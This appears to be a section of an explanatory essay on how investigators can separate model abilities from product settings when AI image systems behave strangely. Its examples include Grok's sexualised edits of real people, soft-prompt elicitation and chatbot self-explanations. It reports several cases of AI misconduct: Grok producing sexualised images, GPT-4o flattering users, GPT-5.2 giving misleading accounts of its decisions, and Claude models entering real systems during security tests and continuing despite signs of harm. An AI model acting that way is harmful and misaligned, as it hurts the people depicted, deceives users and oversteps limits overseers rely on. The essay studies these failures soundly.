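An image model may have abilities that a harmless picture doesn't reveal. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that image models did comparatively well on the kinds of content that regulations cover, but that hostile or ambiguous prompts could still make them fail. The report's website compares Google's Nano Banana Pro with ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on the T2ISafety benchmark. It rates 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results as safe, and 40% of Seedream's. Both models did badly on violent and disturbing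 content.

These scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because the prompts and the grading differ. Nano Banana Pro tended to soften the request and return a milder picture, while Seedream tended either to block the request or to let through a highly toxic result. The results that got past Seedream's filters showed what the filters had been holding back. A mild picture from Nano Banana Pro doesn't show whether the model could have drawn the harsher one, because the system may never have passed on the original request.

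Retraining doesn't settle the matter either, because removing a concept from a model often hides it from ordinary prompts without deleting it.

A refusal doesn't show whether the image model could have done the task. A product may refuse to draw a wiring diagram that its model would have got wrong.

### Grok and photographs of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of other people. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or underwear. X had recently added a button for editing pictures with Grok, and Grok's account publicly posted many of the results, including some that showed children, beneath the original photographs.

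The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures that Grok's account posted over 11 days and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times made a more cautious estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women over nine days. The campaign group did not analyse the requests, so its total doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented people.

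Early in January, Grok's account posted that there had been lapses in safeguards. The chatbot had generated the post in reply to a user, though some news reports treated it as an admission by xAI. The post is no better as evidence than ChatGPT's explanation of the photo nobody had attached.

Musk gave a different account on 14 January. He said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok produced pictures only when users asked, and that it would refuse to make anything illegal. If hostile prompts led to something unexpected, he said, the company fixed the bug immediately.

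By then X had begun to restrict the feature. From 9 January, only paying subscribers could have Grok make images in public replies. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reuters journalists then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. It still produced sexualised versions in most of their attempts, even when they said the person had not agreed.

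A new ability doesn't explain the surge well. Users had already got Grok to redraw women in underwear in May 2025, seven months earlier. A better editing model may have made the later pictures more convincing, but it can't explain why access began to depend on a user's subscription on 9 January. The editing button and the public replies better explain the volume, because the button put the tool next to millions of photographs and the replies showed each result to people who might copy the request.

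Musk's word "bug" fits the sexualised images of children better than it fits the bikini edits. The images of children broke xAI's own rules, so the safeguards failed to do what the company said it intended. Users asked for the bikini edits in plain language, and Grok made them in public for about two weeks before X announced a rule against them for all users. That looks much more like a permissive release decision than a malfunction, although outsiders don't know what xAI's staff expected when they made that decision.

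Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Both set out to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks to its users. That question concerns how the company released Grok's image tools, regardless of what the underlying model had learned to draw.

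## How to tell the causes apart

Regulators investigating Grok can demand records from X, but most people who get a strange picture have only the picture and their prompt, so they have to look for the cause by experimenting. Six steps help to distinguish four possible causes: a new ability, a learned habit, a gap in the input and a product setting.

### Six steps

An investigator should first repeat the request with many random seeds and count how often the behaviour appears. If it appears in 2% of pictures, 20 attempts will miss it about two-thirds of the time, while 150 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Defining the behaviour in advance helps, because after a few odd pictures almost anything looks like another example.

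The next step is to read the prompt that reached the image model, and any logs from the filters and the sampler. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) argues that auditors can't tell whether a stereotype came from the prompt rewriter or the image model without the rewritten prompts. A company might then retrain the image model when the rewriter was at fault. The study used 8,960 test prompts in 15 languages to collect rewritten prompts from commercial systems.

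The third step is to change one setting at a time while keeping the weights fixed. The same study gave the original and rewritten prompts to open image models that have no rewriter, so that only the wording differed. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, used a language model to alter prompts for two versions of Stable Diffusion and for Flux, and got more varied pictures without changing the models. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) also uses the same starting noise for both versions of a prompt, which removes much of the random variation from the comparison. Its evaluator compares each picture with the original prompt, without seeing the rewritten one.

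That paper also shows how behaviour once controlled by a setting can become part of a model's weights. It trains the text encoder to do the rewriter's job, so there is no longer a separate rewriter to switch off. In such a system, the trained network itself could produce an odd addition to a picture that originally came from a rewriter.

The fourth step keeps the settings and changes the model version. This comparison can be unfair, because different image models learn from captions written in different styles. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) warns that a rewriter tuned for one model may produce prompts that another model handles badly. Testing every model with every rewriter is safer.

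The fifth step is to search the training data for similar pictures and captions, and to check what any reward favoured. The sixth is to request the behaviour directly from an older model, or from the same model without the suspect setting. If either produces it, the newer product has not gained a new ability.

| Step | New ability | Learned habit | Gap in the input | Product setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
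| Repeat with many seeds | Works on many versions of the task | Appears across unrelated requests | Becomes rare once the user supplies what was missing | May start suddenly, or in one product only |
| Read the prompt and logs | Prompt sets the task but doesn't give the solution | Nothing in the prompt calls for the detail | Prompt is vague, or a file is missing or blank | Added words, a wrong value or a filter that didn't run |
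| Same weights, new settings | Usually remains | Usually remains | Remains until the input is complete | Stops when the setting changes |
| Same settings, new model | Missing from smaller or less trained versions | Changes with the data or reward | Other models fill the gap in their own way | Often appears in other models too |
| Search the training data | Parts of the task, but few complete examples | Many similar examples, or a reward that favours the detail | Common pictures that match the default | Nothing that explains the change |
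| Try elicitation | Earlier versions fail even with help | Explicit requests can often override it | A detailed request gives a different result | A direct request works without the setting |

These are tendencies, and a single row is rarely enough to identify the cause. For example, a learned habit may disappear when someone changes the sampler, and a product setting may affect only one model.

### An invented example with two models and two configurations

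In this invented example, a company replaces image model A with model B and, on the same day, rewriter 1 with rewriter 2. After the update, the share of pictures containing a legible title that nobody requested rises from 1% to 31%. The company runs 1,000 requests through each of the four combinations of model and rewriter. The table shows three results it might get.

| What drives the titles | Model A, rewriter 1 | Model A, rewriter 2 | Model B, rewriter 1 | Model B, rewriter 2 |
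|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration only | 1% | 31% | 1% | 31% |
| Model only | 1% | 1% | 31% | 31% |
| Both together | 1% | 1% | 1% | 31% |

Users see only the first and last columns, which are the same in every row, so they can't tell the three cases apart however many pictures they collect.

In the configuration case, rewriter 2 adds a title to many prompts, and both models can draw it legibly. In the model case, model B learned from a reward used in training to add titles regardless of the prompt, much as FLUX.2-dev learned to put text on napkins.

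The last case is an interaction, in which the effect of one change depends on the other. Rewriter 2 adds titles to prompts, but model A's lettering is too poor to read. Model B can write a title neatly, but does so only when the prompt includes one. If r is the rate in each combination, the size of the interaction is

I = r(B,2) − r(A,2) − r(B,1) + r(A,1)

This gives zero for the first two rows of the table and 30 percentage points for the third.

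In the third case, we can't single out one change as the cause, because going back to either the old rewriter or the old model would remove all 30 extra points. If we gave each change full credit, we would explain 60 points when there are only 30. The order of the updates doesn't settle it either, since the titles would have appeared after whichever update came second, and people would have blamed that one. We could assign half the effect to each change, but only as a bookkeeping rule.

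The titles reflect both a new ability, model B's better lettering, and a bug in the rewriter's instructions. The company can still decide what to repair. It could remove titles from the instructions and keep the better lettering, which it would lose by restoring model A.

Real interactions are usually less clear-cut. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), two image models had almost the same demographic bias score under their default hidden instructions, 0.859 for Qwen-Image and 0.857 for SANA1.5. With instructions adapted to reduce bias, Qwen-Image's score fell to 0.804 and SANA1.5's fell to 0.746, a drop about twice as large. Testing the models only under their default instructions would not have revealed this difference.

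Small interactions also take many pictures to detect. A common minimum for taking a difference seriously is twice its standard error. If the behaviour appears in about 10% of pictures, an interaction of five percentage points needs nearly 600 pictures in each of the four combinations to reach that minimum.

Changes to training can also interact. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI said the problem may have come from combining changes that "had looked beneficial individually".

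### Measuring how far away an ability lies

When prompts fail to produce a behaviour, the model may lack the ability or the prompts may be wrong. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes a way to measure the distance between a model's normal use and a given behaviour. A language model turns each token of text into a list of numbers. A soft prompt supplies such lists directly, without text. An algorithm gradually adjusts these numbers to bring the model's output closer to the target behaviour, without changing the model's weights.

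The distance is the smallest number of these learned tokens that gets the model to a chosen standard:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

Here M is the model, D is a set of examples of the task, L is the loss with n learned tokens, and T is the highest loss that counts as success. When T has no natural value, Nordby looks for the point where more tokens stop helping much.

Nordby tested small text models. The results for the smallest, with 70 million parameters, show how tasks can differ:

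| Learned tokens | Repeating one token (loss) | Finding a path on a grid (loss) | Predicting chess moves (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.15 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.76 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 0.68 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.11 |

We can compare where the loss in each column stops falling, but not the losses themselves, because they come from different tasks. Four learned tokens were enough for simple repetition, so this ability lay close to normal use. Chess was still improving at 64 tokens and levelled off around 512.

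Failed prompting doesn't prove that an ability is absent, because a person can type only a tiny part of what the model can accept as input, and the input that works may not correspond to any sensible wording. Park and colleagues found the same problem in image models, which could draw small blue circles well before ordinary requests produced them.

A failed soft prompt isn't proof either. Nordby had to stop most of the training runs early for lack of computing power. On the path-finding task, the two larger models did slightly worse with 64 learned tokens than with 16, which suggests the longer prompts needed more training.

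A successful result also needs careful interpretation, because the learned numbers, like the steering vectors used on image models, carry information from their training examples. Even with hundreds of learned tokens, the best chess model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby concludes that the soft prompts were probably using scattered fragments of ability, not releasing a hidden ability to play chess. If one token is enough, most of the skill probably came from the model, but with 512 tokens, much more of it could have come from the prompt.

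The same method should work on an image model that takes its prompt as lists of numbers. In the invented example, an investigator could count how many learned tokens model A needs to draw a legible title. A low number would mean that the model was already close to having the ability. But the method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Asking the chatbot

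Many users investigate a strange picture by asking the chatbot that delivered it. When Android Authority questioned Gemini about its "restored" photos, the first answers were stock apologies. Later answers were more fitting and seemed to reflect that the result was creepy, but they gave no new information about the cause.

The apology that news outlets attributed to Grok shows how easily a request's wording can determine the answer. According to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), a user had asked for a "heartfelt apology note". When another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote that the images were "just pixels".

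Research gives a more favourable picture of some self-explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. A second model then had to predict how the first would answer a similar question, once with the explanation and once without it. If A₁ is the accuracy with the explanation and A₀ the accuracy without it, the score is

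(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, it removes a fifth of the errors and scores 20%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also raised accuracy more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, so models seem to have some information about themselves that other models lack.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models gave the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving it into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

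This research tests how a model explains its own answers, but a chat model that explains a picture is often describing the work of a separate image model. It may have the prompt it wrote and the finished picture, but it doesn't normally have access to the starting noise, the sampler's steps or the filters' scores. Even if it could explain its own answers perfectly, it might still have to guess why something unexpected appeared in the picture.

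A correct self-description may not come from self-knowledge. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) examines whether models make true claims about themselves because the claims are true, or only because they have learned statements that happen to fit. In one experiment, a model became good at a decision task before it could describe its decisions. Early in training, its decisions correlated at 0.82 with the right ones, but its descriptions correlated at only 0.25 with what it did. Later the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself.

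*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that asking for an explanation may change the decision itself, and notes that the same model can explain the same input differently on another run. A user can check for this inconsistency by asking the same question in several new conversations. The user can also show the chatbot a picture from a different product and ask why it drew that. If the chatbot explains that picture just as confidently, its account of its own picture deserves little trust.

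A chatbot's explanation can still suggest what to test. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on language models that act in worrying ways, uses a model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then tests them by changing the model's surroundings. It draws a conclusion only when independent experiments agree. If ChatGPT attributes odd pictures to a blank attachment, a user can attach a real photo instead and see whether the odd pictures stop.

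### When a patch works

A successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the cause, because a filter can stop a behaviour that began somewhere else. OpenAI's language models, for example, developed a habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward connected with a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and employees soon noticed the goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

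Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that OpenAI had published Codex's instructions, which told the model twice not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Outsiders saw this patch before they learned that the cause was in the model's weights. Someone who saw the goblin mentions stop after a change to the instructions might have wrongly concluded that the old instructions had caused them.

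Where a patch is applied also limits what we can learn from it. The restrictions that X announced in January covered "the Grok account", as quoted in Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that by the time of the Reuters tests, that account was no longer producing sexualised pictures in such large numbers, although Grok still made them on request. The patch had changed what appeared in public but had not removed the ability.

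The same mistake is possible in the other direction. In the configuration case of the invented example, the company could train model B to ignore titles in prompts. The titles would disappear from the images, although the rewriter had caused them and would still be adding titles to the prompts.

A patch is better evidence when the investigator can undo it. If the behaviour stops when someone changes a setting, returns when they change it back, and grows stronger as they turn the setting up, the setting is very likely part of the cause. Effects that nobody targeted are also useful evidence. For example, removing a reward for creature words should reduce all such words, including any missing from the list in Codex's instructions.

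### A misconfiguration and a model's conduct

The same incident can involve both a faulty setting and a fault in the model. An example from outside image systems is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic later regretted relying so heavily on those statements. For the most serious case, it replayed parts of the record with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible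 harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped using real targets only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now judges the models' conduct misaligned, citing biased reasoning and recklessness. In a simulated version of that case, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. So the open connection made the incidents possible, and the choice of model affected what happened next. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still describes the incidents as a problem with how companies obtain their tests, not four separate model failures, which explains how the models reached real systems better than it explains what they did there.

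### What the labels do

The choice between "bug" and "emergent" also affects whom people hold responsible. A bug sounds small, accidental and easy to fix, so the word can hide deliberate decisions, such as putting Grok's editing button beside other people's photographs. When xAI apologised for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, it blamed "deprecated code" in an update, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Even if that explanation was accurate, it leaves open who approved the update and what tests they ran.

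A company can disclaim responsibility more completely by calling a behaviour emergent, because the word suggests that nobody could have foreseen it. The label can also work as advertising, since a model that surprises its makers sounds powerful. A company would gain both benefits if it described Gemini's historical pictures as an unpredictable result of advanced AI instead of the result of a rule it had written.

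Talking about the chatbot as if it were a person has a similar effect. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* argues that headlines about Grok's apology shift responsibility from xAI to the software.

Both labels also have good uses. An engineer who calls something a bug makes a claim that others can check and accepts that the company has something to repair. The word doesn't have to excuse anyone. Anthropic's first report on the intrusions followed the engineering custom of reviewing failures without blaming individuals, and the company still said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

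A researcher who calls an ability emergent may be giving a useful warning that tests of smaller models didn't predict it and that a fixed list of tests will miss others. A company that takes this warning seriously must also test for abilities it didn't plan and be ready to withdraw a product. If it knows its models may behave unexpectedly, it can hardly use that as an excuse when they do.

People can avoid some of these problems by naming the part of the system that caused the behaviour and the decision that allowed it. "The rewriter added ancestry to historical requests, and Google released it without an exception" is more informative than either label, if the evidence supports it. This kind of description also allows for several people sharing responsibility, including a user who deliberately asked for a harmful picture.

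### What outsiders would need to see

Outsiders can check such a statement only if companies disclose more than they do now. Ezell and colleagues list what investigators of AI agents need, and most of it applies to image systems too. They want companies to record the inputs and outputs of each component, including filters, and to log changes for every version. An incident report should name the exact version of the model and the system, and give details such as the random seed when these are not sensitive.

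For an image system, the most useful disclosures would be these:

- The rewritten prompt for every picture, whatever its length, and the instructions that the rewriter followed.
- The filters that acted on a request, and whether they blocked it before or after the system made a picture.
- Separate version numbers for the chat model, rewriter, image model, sampler and filters, with the date of each change.
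- A way to bypass the rewriter and to fix the seed, so that others can repeat a test.
- Continued access to older versions, without which nobody outside can fill in all four combinations of model and configuration.

Searching the training data requires deeper access. According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants independent investigators to have this access after serious incidents involving AI agents. They would be able to run the models, read full records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests retraining a model without part of the data, which is expensive but directly tests whether that part mattered.

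Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish everything, since prompts may contain private information and a detailed account of a filter could help people get round it. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies redact sensitive records in their reports, keep the full versions for a limited time and show them to investigators on request. Companies could store everything for a short default period and extend it when someone reports an incident. If a user then reported a strange picture quickly, the prompt behind it would be more likely to still exist.
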